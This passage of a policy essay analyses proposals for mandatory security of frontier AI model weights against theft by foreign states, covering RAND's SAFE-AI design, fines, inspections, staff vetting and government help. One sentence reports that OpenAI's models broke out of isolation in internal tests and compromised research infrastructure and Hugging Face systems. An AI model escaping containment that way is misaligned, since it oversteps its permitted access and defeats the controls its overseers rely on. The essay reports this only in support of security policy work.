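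A mandate works only if officials can set a level of security that companies can reach and can tell whether they have reached it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's June blueprint of the same title, found that the blueprint's most important duties depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, also pointed to a 2022 law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report. Security against theft is somewhat easier to assess than most of what Khan reviewed, because RAND has at least published a scale for it, but a regulator would still need people who can apply that scale.

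Politics may also keep the minimum low. CSIS found that the most demanding state AI bills had failed, while more modest ones that matched what industry already did had become law. A federal security standard could easily end up requiring only the security that leading companies already have.

In the five-developer example, even a rule that only brought the laggard up to the others' 85 percent would raise the chance that all five withstand attack from about 10 percent to about 44 percent. It would also stop the leaders from slipping back. But the attacker would still be more likely than not to steal at least one model. For a 90 percent chance that nobody loses a model, every developer would need about a 98 percent chance of withstanding the campaign against it. The weakest-link argument therefore makes a good case for a modest rule that covers everyone, but requiring SL4 or SL5 needs further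 evidence that companies can reach those levels.

### Who wants compulsion, and in what form

Advocates agree more about the problem than about how to address it. The signers of the September letter want a statute. They asked the Senate to empower the government, rather than the companies, to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI", and to make independent audits compulsory. They complained that outsiders can't tell whether companies keep their own security commitments, but didn't propose a security level or mention foreign intelligence services.

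*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal, comes closer to a security mandate. It would have federal agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, as the government already does for nuclear facilities, and require safeguards for each level. Federal examiners stationed inside the companies would then test whether those safeguards protect the models from theft and misuse. The proposal relies on the market-failure argument, saying that companies too often put profit ahead of public safety. It doesn't specify whether Congress or the president should create the system, or how well models must be protected from state attackers.

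Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) propose executive action in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published on November 30 in Just Security, a national-security law journal. They argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national-security responsibility rather than a private business decision. A president can act faster than Congress, which matters if the danger is near. But a successor can undo executive action, so it only partly answers the complaint that promises don't last.

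Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* went further than most, predicting that the US government would end up running the most advanced AI work itself because private companies could not keep out a determined state without government help. Anyone who accepts that prediction has less reason to want a statute that regulates private labs.

CNAS's January 2025 paper called for higher security standards but not a general mandate. It recommended that the NSA and other agencies work with companies to develop, implement and verify enhanced security protocols. It proposed mandatory security only as a condition for exporting large numbers of advanced chips to overseas data centers. Two months later, *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025), also from CNAS, urged the government to work with the private sector to "uplift security requirements"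 for labs and data centers. This leaves open whether the requirements would be compulsory, since "requirements" suggests compulsion but "work with" suggests agreement. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so these are the views of the individual writers.

Some of the people most worried about theft don't call for a legal requirement. Thiergart's task force wants developers to have the option of SL5, and they would need that option before anyone could sensibly require SL5.

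### What developers ask the law to require

OpenAI and Anthropic both now want federal law to impose a security duty. OpenAI's June blueprint lists "model weight security requirements" among the minimum a federal framework should contain. Companies would have to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, and report unauthorized access to sensitive weights. The blueprint also proposes that outside assessors certified by CAISI periodically examine the largest developers, with model security among their first subjects. It doesn't specify which attackers the protections must stop.

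OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls on governments to require not just developers but also the services that host and run models, the businesses that offer them to customers, and users to secure the systems they control. Including hosts makes sense as a protection against theft, because a company that runs a model for others may hold a full copy of its weights. But OpenAI gave containment as its reason, because its own models had broken out of their isolation during internal tests and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

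Anthropic's framework has more detail and mentions "sophisticated state actors" as a threat to weights and training infrastructure. Developers would have to maintain a security program that covers the weights, the systems that train and run models, and access by outside partners. They would regularly hire or assign people to try to break in, then tell a federal agency what kinds of weaknesses they found and whether they had fixed them. Anthropic also supports trials in which government agencies run such tests themselves or jointly with the company. This may be the framework's most useful idea for defending against state attackers, because an agency that routinely breaks into foreign networks is better placed than most private testers to imitate a foreign intelligence service. A developer would have 15 days to report a theft of weights, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act.

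Anthropic would also require the program to be "scaled to the consequences of compromise". This addresses the market failure, because those consequences include harm to the public as well as to the company. But like a duty of reasonable security, it would leave regulators and developers to argue over whether a given model needed SL4.

The enforcement provisions are much weaker. Anthropic would have the agency seek civil penalties when a developer fails to conduct required evaluations, publish a framework or report an incident, but not when it fails to maintain an adequate security program. A company could therefore be penalized for lying about its security program, but might face no penalty for poor security that it described honestly. Neither company asks for a duty to withstand state attackers, so their support for legal security requirements doesn't show that they would accept one.

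## How a mandatory regime would work

SAFE-AI, a hypothetical program for developers of high-risk models, is probably the most detailed public design for a mandatory security regime. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at RAND describe it in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, and based it on how the United States gets other industries to protect dangerous or sensitive things. They present it as one of four options and think it may be warranted if policymakers believe frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.

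### Lessons from other industries

The case for SAFE-AI rests mainly on a comparison of US security programs for chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the electric grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services and government contractors. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025, but mostly about which security measures developers find hard and where the government could help. Relatively few of the 17 worked at AI companies, and a change of administration made some officials reluctant to talk.

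Mitch and colleagues found four elements in every program, and companies complied less when one was weak. A program needs a body in charge with legal power, staff and technical skill. The electricity industry had voluntary standards for years, but some companies didn't fully follow them until Congress added penalties in 2005. The federal office that enforces health-privacy rules has legal power but too few staff. Its investigative staff shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially.

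A program also needs clear security requirements, and someone has to keep them current. Chemical plants had to meet 18 outcome-based standards, such as deterring theft, but officials did not revise the accompanying cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade.

Independent verification matters because companies overrate their own security. The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basics such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. But outside checks can fail too. Some scanning tools used in the payment-card program missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

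The last element is enforcement. Agencies can fine a company, withdraw a license or contract, or publish its failings, but most use these powers sparingly and first give the company a chance to fix the problem.

None of this shows which program best protects companies from theft, because Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on the security of the companies covered to draw firm conclusions. The four elements therefore explain compliance better than they explain security. The chemical program is probably the closest precedent for SAFE-AI, since it was mandatory, outcome-based and limited to high-risk sites. The government can no longer enforce the chemical program because its legal authority expired in 2023.

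### Four approaches compared

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI: legal standards that a government regulator enforces | High | High | High |
| Authorization for developers that serve federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

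These ratings by Mitch and colleagues are rough judgments. Their report rates the burden of industry certification as light in its summary, for example, but moderate in a later table. The ranking on compliance is easier to trust because it follows from how the options work. Only a statute can bind an unwilling developer. That is a considerable advantage if the developer with the weakest security largely determines whether a rival state gets a frontier model.

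The ranking on security depends on how well the regulator does its job. The researchers warn that a government agency may lack the expertise to regulate a fast-moving technology, and that companies with no say in the rules may treat them as a checklist. A consortium would know the technology better, but it would write rules for its own members.

### SAFE-AI from statute to inspection

SAFE-AI would begin with an act of Congress turning CAISI, which now tests models and writes guidance, into an AI Safety and Security Institute that could set requirements, inspect developers and punish them. The president would appoint, and the Senate would confirm, a five-member board to oversee major decisions.

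Congress is already considering similar regulators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would each give a new Commerce Department regulator the power to block dangerous models. They are a revised FRONTIER Act, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which is separate from RAND's SAFE-AI. None would override stronger state laws, a change from the FRONTIER Act's July text. All three would set up evaluations of advanced models, whereas RAND's regulator would focus on how well developers protect them.

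Under SAFE-AI, a developer would register its models through a secure portal and report the compute used to train them. The institute would use those figures to assign the developer to a tier, and only developers in the top tier would have to meet standards for withstanding state attackers.

A top-tier developer would next look for weaknesses in its systems, buildings, staffing and suppliers, and write a security plan. The plan would have to meet baseline prescriptive standards, which specify controls and how to install them, and outcome-based standards, which leave the method open. Mitch and colleagues illustrate the difference with a university building that holds dangerous chemicals. Requiring a fence makes little sense on an open campus, but if the rule is only that the building be secure, the university can control who enters it instead. The drawback of outcome-based standards is that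 someone must decide whether the chosen method is good enough.

The institute's staff would review the plan, then inspect the site, interview security staff and executives, and compare their findings with the plan. Teams from the NSA or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could carry out penetration tests, trying to break in as a real attacker would. These teams already do this free of charge for defense contractors.

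Between visits, developers would scan their networks for known flaws and send in the results. Each quarter they would report minor incidents and how quickly they detected and responded to them. They would have to report serious incidents, such as data theft, within 72 hours of discovering them. Employees could report violations confidentially, with legal protection against retaliation.

If inspectors found a failure, the institute would normally start with a corrective action plan. A developer might have 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days to fix a moderate one, and officials could adjust these deadlines at monthly check-ins. Fines would follow only if the developer failed to carry out the plan. For repeated or severe violations, the institute could also halt training or deployment, and it could publish the developer's name.

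SAFE-AI relies on government inspectors, whereas the July FRONTIER Act relies on auditors and licensed verifiers that the developer hires. A developer that chooses its own verifier has some reason to choose a lenient one, although the government could revoke a bad verifier's license. Government inspectors avoid that conflict, but the institute would have to compete for them with the companies they inspect. Suitable people are scarce under either system. In June, Khan expected the certified assessors and evaluation methods in OpenAI's blueprint to take years to build. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has nonetheless given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues, so the first audits may start before anyone has settled what an auditor needs to know.

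### The level SAFE-AI aims at

In their summary, Mitch and colleagues rate SAFE-AI high on security because it "defends against nation-state threats". But according to the notes to the design, the prescriptive baseline is about SL3, and the outcome-based standards would generally aim for SL3 and SL4. A developer that met them would have no assurance against a state's top-priority operations. The lower target is reasonable for a first rule, since RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. The same report's scheme for federal suppliers calls for SL5, but only for models that handle Secret and Top Secret data.

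The sample outcome-based standard would require developers to prevent sophisticated state actors from accessing, copying or tampering with model weights, with no allowance for failure. Even SL5 doesn't guarantee that. A developer with excellent SL4 defenses could therefore meet the level in the notes and still violate the standard. A regulator could avoid this by requiring defenses that would probably stop most OC4 operations, and by judging the defenses themselves rather than waiting for a theft.

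### Whether the fines would deter

Fines under SAFE-AI would depend on the seriousness of the violation. A gap in documentation or a late incident report might cost a developer $100,000 to $500,000, and repeated failure to install core controls might cost $500,000 to $10 million. Fines for critical violations, such as willful negligence or a systemic security failure, would start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day until the developer fixed the problem. A note suggests capping total fines at, for example, 2 percent of annual revenue.

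Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported that November in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is $68 billion on an annual basis, so the 2 percent cap would be $1.36 billion. A critical violation would reach the cap after 270 days. For a company of any size, the cap is about a week's revenue.

In the earlier hypothetical example, a company was $200 million a year better off without a security program. A critical fine would cancel that gain in 38 days. Once the fine started, almost any company would be better off fixing the problem.

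A company has less incentive to comply before it has been fined. Even if the penalty were the full $1.36 billion, the threat would outweigh the yearly saving from not complying only if the company saw at least a 15 percent chance each year of having to pay. Regulators in other industries mostly reserve penalties for serious or repeated violations, which suggests the chance would be lower. A company could also wait for an inspector to object, meet the deadline in the corrective plan, and keep what it had saved until then.

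A company that had neglected SL4 altogether could not get the necessary hardware in place within 30 days. Strict deadlines would therefore give companies a good reason to start early, unless they expected officials to grant extensions. Congress could avoid this problem by forbidding a developer to train a top-tier model until the institute had approved its security plan. Nuclear operators similarly need a license before they can run a plant. SAFE-AI includes approval of the plan but doesn't clearly require it before training. The MONITOR Act would require approval only before release, when the model could already have been stolen.

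The cap also fails for developers with little revenue. Below $500 million, 2 percent of annual revenue is less than the $10 million starting fine, and a laboratory with a frontier model but no sales would owe nothing. SAFE-AI could avoid this by adding a fixed sum as an alternative maximum, as the EU does.

Suspension would be a much bigger threat than the daily fine to a company the size of Anthropic. A complete halt to sales would cost it about $186 million in revenue a day, 37 times the fine. But officials might hesitate to cut off so many customers, and a halt to sales would not in itself protect the weights already on the company's servers. Under SAFE-AI, one institute and its board would make the decision. The July FRONTIER Act gave the power to seek civil penalties to the US attorney general and any state attorneys general who opted in, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, so one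 reluctant official could not have blocked a case.

### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the November 2026 proposal, which names no author or sponsor, would assign models to hazard levels by how dangerous they are, whereas SAFE-AI classifies them by training compute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would together set the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. These bodies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.

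The proposal borrows from both the Energy Department's nuclear categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Both systems sensibly require stronger precautions for greater dangers, but they fit theft imperfectly. Biosafety levels mainly protect people from accidental exposure, whereas a foreign intelligence service steals a model deliberately. A model might also rank low for weapons and cyberattacks but still be worth stealing because it speeds up a rival's research. The scale would therefore have to account for a model's value to a thief as well as the harm a criminal could do with it.

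The proposal's resident examiners, like those at the largest banks, would improve on SAFE-AI's visits. They would have full access to facilities and models but would examine only national security matters, not content moderation or business decisions. Because they would be there every day, they could notice problems that a company can tidy up before a scheduled inspection, such as a forgotten copy of the weights or a rule that engineers routinely ignore. Over time, however, examiners may come to share the company's view of what is practical. Their access would also make them targets for recruitment by foreign intelligence services, so they would need as much supervision as the company's own staff.

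Enforcement is the weak part of the proposal. Its only provisions for civil liability and penalties are in the section on AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, and they apply to companies that knowingly hide serious risks, recklessly disregard warnings or misrepresent their systems. The proposal specifies no fine, deadline or suspension for a company whose commercial model an examiner finds easy to steal.

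### Checking for an attacker who leaves no trace

A theft of weights can go unnoticed, so an inspector can't rely on a developer's clean record. The 72-hour rule doesn't solve this, because the 72 hours begin only when the developer discovers the theft. The quarterly figures could even mislead an inspector, since a developer with poor alarms would have few incidents to report.

An inspector could measure how well a developer detects intrusions by secretly staging some. Suppose government testers break in 20 times in a year and the developer's staff catch them 15 times. If the staff also caught six real intruders, a reasonable estimate is eight real intrusions, two of them unnoticed. The true number could well be higher, because a foreign service is probably stealthier than the testers. But the inspector would at least have a measure that didn't depend on the developer's own reports.

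Proving that the whole defense would hold is much harder. If testers fail to steal the weights, that shows only that one team with their time, money and skill failed once. Imitating a single OC4 operation could take the government a year and cost up to $10 million.

One failed break-in attempt would prove little. To be 95 percent confident that OC4 operations succeed less than 15 percent of the time, an inspector would need to see 19 independent attempts fail in a row. Lowering that limit to 2 percent would require 149 straight failures and perhaps $1.5 billion per developer, and the developer would have replaced much of its system before the tests were over. A single successful break-in, however, would be enough to show that the security plan has a flaw.

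Inspectors would probably learn more by testing the defenses piece by piece. They could give testers an ordinary engineer's account, assuming an attacker has already got that far, and see what the testers can reach. Inspectors could also try to send out a file of random numbers as large as the weights, which would produce a result they can check and a court can understand. The slow link in RAND's example needs at least 23 days to carry the weights, so an alarm that stopped the transfer within two days would limit the loss to about 9 percent of the file.

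Piecemeal tests cover only the attacks that testers can think of and are willing to use. The NSA may know techniques that private testers don't, but it might not want to reveal them by using them on a company's network. Enforcing an outcome-based standard for withstanding the best attackers would therefore depend largely on officials' judgment of the security plan, which Mitch and colleagues acknowledge is subjective.

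The clearest evidence of a silent theft might be US intelligence finding an American company's model running on a foreign government's computers. Mitch and colleagues discuss intelligence-sharing under their voluntary option, not as part of SAFE-AI. A regulator would also need the intelligence agency's consent to use this evidence to fine a developer, and the agency might refuse in order to protect its source.

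## The case for government help before compulsion

No company can provide some of the defenses that SL5 requires. A developer can install alarms and buy better hardware, but it cannot check a job applicant against classified files, intercept a foreign agency's messages or attack its own network with software flaws that only the NSA knows about. Several writers who worry about theft therefore want the government to help with these defenses before it imposes a legal duty, or at least at the same time. If Congress required SL5 tomorrow, every frontier developer would be breaking the law, and officials would have to ignore the violations or shut down the industry.

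The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that private companies lack the tools and legal powers to counter state attackers alone. The Trump administration accepts at least part of that argument. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form security partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships could include joint research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". The deadline passed on October 3, and the memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish which companies joined or what they received.

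The argument is strongest for SL5 and parts of SL4. Most SL3 measures, such as requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, need no help from a spy agency. If the security reviews reported in December are right, OpenAI and Anthropic have not clearly met SL3, so a lack of government help cannot be the only reason developers fall short.

### A sprint toward SL5

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay by Sella Nevo, contains the most detailed plan for government help. It was published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, wants the United States to have the option of Security Level 5 (SL5) within two to three years. The government would develop the tools without yet requiring anyone to use them. If a model later became vital to national security, its developer or a government agency could protect it quickly.

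The plan has five workstreams:

| Workstream | What the government would do | Main agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Find weaknesses in AI companies' code, replace unsafe parts, and make it easier to prove mathematically that code behaves as intended | NSA; Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA |
| Hardware | Share anti-tampering technology, fund more secure chips, and trace where components come from | DARPA; National Science Foundation; Commerce Department |
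| People | Develop staff screening, advise on access controls, and set up ways for employees to report threats | CISA; CAISI; Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) |
| Facilities | Study, pilot and then build data centers that meet SL5 | Defense and Energy Departments; CAISI |
| Security operations | Attack important AI systems in regular exercises, and collect and share intelligence on threats to them | NSA; US Cyber Command; CIA |

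The White House's National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the work. Nevo considers each measure worthwhile on its own, so agencies could start before anyone had organized the whole program.

The only large figure Nevo gives is "tens of billions" of dollars for full-scale facilities, and there is no total budget. The government would own these facilities and run them with private partners, much as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories. Before that, agencies would build small pilot sites that could run models but not train them. A pilot site could also serve as an emergency shelter for a model whose importance became clear only after training, though moving the model there would not undo an earlier theft.

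The timetable looks optimistic for the buildings. Two or three years may be enough to audit code and complete a pilot site, but the full-scale facilities depend on the results of the pilots, and Nevo sets no dates for the separate stages. A sprint would probably produce a tested design and a set of tools, with large-scale SL5 training following some time later.

Nevo also argues that having the option of SL5 does not in itself slow AI development. That is true while engineers are designing the tools, but a company that moved its researchers onto an isolated network would face the same loss of speed that makes companies reluctant to spend on security now. Better tools could reduce that loss but probably not eliminate it.

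### Guidelines tested in a working facility

In an August 2026 report on the automation of AI research, IFP proposed a smaller first step. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centers would agree on guidelines for protecting model weights at SL4 or SL5, then test them in a government facility. The centers, which include parts of RAND, are private organizations that do long-term work for federal agencies.

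Agreement matters because the experts RAND consulted in 2024 were so divided about the upper security levels. Existing standards also leave gaps. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 of RAND's measures for SL2 to SL4 with five established sets of security guidance and found no detailed standard for several important measures, including monitoring how software interacts with the weights. A company told to follow recognized best practice would have little guidance on those measures.

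A working facility could settle some of the disputes by experiment. For example, engineers could run a model behind a limit on outgoing data, measure how much work the limit delayed, and have government testers try to get the weights out. A regulator that later wanted to require the limit would have evidence of how much it slows work.

IFP cites RAND estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a proof-of-concept facility and $277 million to $345 million for an enterprise-scale one. Even $345 million is less than two days of Anthropic's revenue at its late-2026 rate, so the largest developers could afford to build one themselves. A better reason for the government to build one is that intelligence agencies could contribute secret knowledge and every developer could use the results. These facilities would run models but not train them, which partly explains why they would cost so much less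 than Nevo's full program.

The pending Senate bill for an NSA playbook would produce similar written guidance. According to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*, the NSA would have to work with major AI developers and national laboratories, and the playbook should cover theft of model weights, insiders and espionage. A playbook is cheaper and quicker to produce than a prototype, but nobody would have to show that its advice works at the scale of a frontier data center.

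### Intelligence about attackers

A developer has to decide how much to spend on security without knowing how badly a foreign government wants its model. Its records may show an attempted break-in, but probably not whether it was part of a routine (OC4) or top-priority (OC5) operation. US intelligence may know. An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government sends companies too much technical detail they can get elsewhere and too few of the broad assessments that executives need.

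Much of the useful intelligence is secret, and sharing it could put its source at risk. Agencies can still warn developers with a "tearline", a version of a report that leaves out how they obtained the information. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service is sending fake job offers to AI engineers. It writes a tearline that lists the email addresses and malicious software involved, and a lead agency passes it to every developer. The developers search their systems and report the results, even if they find nothing. The lead agency combines the results without naming the companies, sends them to the intelligence agencies, and gives more details to any developer that was a target.

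Agencies can also issue public warnings, as the NSA, FBI and CISA did in September 2026 about Chinese distillation of American models (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). A public warning reaches even developers that avoid the government, but attackers can read it too.

Sharing more information does not always improve security. A small security team can miss an important warning among dozens of minor ones, and Mitch and colleagues found that industry made little use of many past government sharing schemes. They suggest that the government ask developers what they need before it builds another scheme, and that it name one agency as the developers' main contact.

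IFP would go beyond warnings and have the FBI, NSA and CIA help developers with counterintelligence, which means finding and thwarting spies. The agencies would help companies monitor software, separate sensitive projects and watch their buildings. They would also run operations to track and mislead industrial spies, presumably through tactics such as letting a spy steal a worthless file. Companies are already building some of this capacity themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have hired from US intelligence to resist state espionage (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). A former CIA officer brings experience but can't give a company the CIA's informants or legal powers.

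### Break-in tests by government teams

Private firms already test developers' defenses by trying to break in. Government teams can add secret intelligence about how particular states operate, and they can run longer tests. Commercial tests typically last two or three months, according to Mitch and colleagues, whereas a CISA team spent eight months imitating a state attacker inside one federal agency. A slow attack better imitates an intelligence service, which may wait months for an employee to make a mistake.

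Nevo proposes quarterly exercises that use undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and testers who start with an employee's access. A shortage of skilled testers may be the main constraint. Testing five developers every quarter would mean 20 exercises a year, and if each took as long as CISA's, the government would need more than 13 teams working all year. Military testing teams already have trouble keeping staff, and federal cost-cutting reduced CISA's team in early 2025. Most exercises would have to be much shorter than CISA's, with an occasional long one.

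Developers may also hesitate to let a government team into their networks. They have trade secrets and customers' data to protect, and might fear that officials would use any weakness found as a reason for closer scrutiny. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with "purple team" exercises, in which the attackers tell the company's defenders what they are doing as they do it. The defenders learn faster and the company keeps more control, but the exercise can't test whether the defenders would notice a real intruder.

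### What a security clearance can and cannot do

Clearances would let developers' staff see intelligence that agencies cannot put in a tearline. They would also give developers some assurance about the people they trust with their model weights. These uses are separate, since someone can need a background check without needing to read secret documents.

People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own; a federal agency normally sponsors one for its own employee or for a contractor whose work requires access to classified information. Berkeley Lab, for example, holds no classified material, and only a limited number of its staff have Energy Department clearances because their work requires them, according to the lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual*. Many researchers at frontier developers do no government work that requires a clearance. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government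 could clear those in sensitive roles anyway, because their work matters to the nation.

The DCSA, which carries out most clearance investigations, had a substantial backlog in 2025, and a case could take months. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) lists clearance delays among the main barriers to bringing outside experts into government during an AI crisis. Waiting times may now be falling. In June 2026 the agency said AI was taking background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The software makes small decisions and passes the results to a person. If the most demanding investigations speed up as much, the backlog will be a much weaker objection to giving developers' staff clearances.

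Clearance investigators look for things that could make a person disloyal or easy to pressure, such as close foreign ties or money trouble. After granting a clearance, the government keeps checking criminal, financial and terrorism databases. A clearance is useful, but it shows only that officials found no disqualifying risk, not that the person is loyal. Vetting may miss a careless employee, a spy with a clean record or someone who later decides to take a bribe.

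Checks also flag innocent people, usually more of them than spies. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, two of whom are spies, and a check catches a spy 80 percent of the time and wrongly flags 3 percent of everyone else. On average it would flag about 30 innocent people and 1.6 spies. Since only about one flagged person in 20 would be a spy, a flag would justify investigating someone further but would be a poor reason to fire them.

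State law makes it harder for companies to run these checks themselves. If a Californian employer hires an outside investigator, it must tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the employee request a copy of the report. A counterintelligence specialist told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The article proposes that the government keep the sensitive findings to itself and give the company only a recommendation about access. That would protect sources, but an employee who lost a job over a mistaken finding would struggle to challenge it.

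### A workforce with many foreign nationals

Only US citizens can get a security clearance. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad as of July 2023, according to a study that Just Security cites. The share without citizenship must be smaller, since the figure includes naturalized citizens and Americans with foreign degrees. Even so, requiring everyone at a frontier developer to hold a clearance would exclude a large share of the people who build the models, and some would probably join competitors abroad.

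A blunt rule can cut off more users than it targets, as a federal order did in 2026. On June 12, the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, quotes the letter. Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on June 30.

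Just Security recommends vetting employees according to the harm they could do. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and government watchlists. Those who use unreleased models would face questions about travel, business and contacts abroad, and the few who could move raw weights would face the most thorough investigation and continued monitoring. The SL5 Standard, drafted by the industry task force that Thiergart co-leads, takes a similar approach. If a developer could restrict weight access to a few dozen people, as some of RAND's experts advised, strict vetting would affect only a small part of its workforce.

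For non-citizens, the government could run parts of a clearance investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a clearance. Mitch and colleagues note that the DCSA would need new legal authority to do this. The Energy Department already has a separate approval process for foreign nationals at its national laboratories, which Berkeley Lab describes. This precedent is useful but contested. In January 2026, The Washington Times reported on a letter calling for an end to Chinese scientists' work on critical technologies at the laboratories. The article said that as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals had received access in recent years, and that vetting was insufficient and could overwhelm the screeners.

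If only a few people at a company are cleared, its security chief might learn from a secret briefing that a supplier is working for a foreign service, but be unable to tell the engineers why they must replace the supplier's equipment. The briefing would also have to take place in a specially secured room, which a young company may not have. For most daily decisions, a good tearline (a version of the intelligence that can be shared more widely) would probably help more than a handful of clearances.

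### What developers should owe in return

Supporters of government help disagree about whether it should carry conditions. The Cipher Brief mostly favors help without them: more intelligence, a lead agency and detailed but voluntary guidelines. One practical advantage is that a developer is more likely to show government testers its worst weaknesses if the findings cannot lead to a fine.

NSPM-11 also relies on willing companies, but it may involve more of a bargain. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues in his and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the government is creating leverage over companies whose models it cannot build itself. It offers them contracts and security partnerships, and in return demands that no supplier be able to disable or substantially change a system without government approval.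 That condition keeps the models available to the government but does little to stop anyone from stealing them. A bargain aimed at preventing theft would offer free break-in tests to developers that agreed to fix the weaknesses they found.

Nevo proposes something close to this. The quarterly exercises would involve "mandating rapid remediation of critical findings", but Nevo doesn't specify what legal power would back the mandate. A developer that expected expensive repairs might refuse the exercises if it could.

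Help could also be the first stage of a program that ends in a mandate. Nevo writes that the government could later require the new tools, reward their use or leave companies to choose. IFP asks Congress for transparency rules now but wants to avoid creating a regulatory system that officials are likely to misuse. Others think the danger is too great for gradual steps. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2025) argued that the government should treat AI labs as strategic national assets and that half-measures would fail. Feldman and colleagues also want presidential action to make Washington responsible for the labs' security. Help on that scale could turn into control. That worry has grown since *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the agency's recent efforts to a secret regulatory regime.

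Waiting for government help before imposing any duty could mean a long delay. The White House's AI Action Plan called for work on guidelines for protecting AI systems in July 2025, and IFP was still asking for guidelines on model weights 13 months later. Congress could avoid an open-ended wait by putting both stages into one law. The law could require SL3 soon, because companies can largely reach it on their own, and make SL4 compulsory a fixed time after a government prototype passed its tests. If the prototype failed, companies would not face a duty that nobody yet knew how to meet.

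### The developer that declines help

The main objection to relying on help alone is that the least careful developer can refuse it. Mitch and colleagues rated voluntary collaboration low partly because it improves security only at companies that engage with the government. It is also hard to tell which companies do. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies in the government's voluntary testing program (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

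In the earlier example of five developers, suppose government help raises the four careful ones to a 95 percent chance of withstanding a state's campaign, but the fifth declines it and stays at 20 percent. The chance that all five withstand such a campaign is about 16 percent. If the fifth accepts help and reaches 60 percent, that chance rises to about 49 percent. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the fifth developer, which may be the least interested in help.

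Supporters of help can answer that some developers neglect security because it costs too much. In the other invented example, a security program would have cost a company $400 million a year and saved it $200 million, so the company turned it down. If public research and free testing cut the company's cost to $150 million, it would buy the program without any law. Published guidelines and better chips would also be available to a developer that never spoke to the NSA.

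Cheaper security won't persuade a company that underestimates the threat or doesn't want officials to see its weaknesses. Access to government expertise doesn't guarantee an ambitious target either. Nevo pointed out in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Its parent company, Google, was already handling classified data.

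## Security as a condition of federal contracts and land

A developer that turns down free security help may still want the government's money, land or permits. Officials can require security measures as a condition of all three without asking Congress to pass a law covering the whole industry. Companies can decline the terms, so this approach is less coercive than a mandate, but it affects only those that want what the government offers.

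Contract terms can also change quickly. At the start of October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, issued a policy on AI contracts that officials could use immediately, before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

### SecureAI, step by step

Mitch and colleagues designed SecureAI Authorization for developers whose models federal agencies use. It would need no new statute. The White House budget office would issue a memo, and the council that writes federal purchasing rules would require authorization for every AI system an agency buys. The program would extend FedRAMP, through which the GSA vets cloud services before agencies use them. A developer would go through five steps:

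1. A new FedRAMP office for AI sets the model's impact level, based on how agencies will use the model and how sensitive their data is.
2. The developer chooses an accredited outside assessor with expertise in AI security, who tests its defenses.
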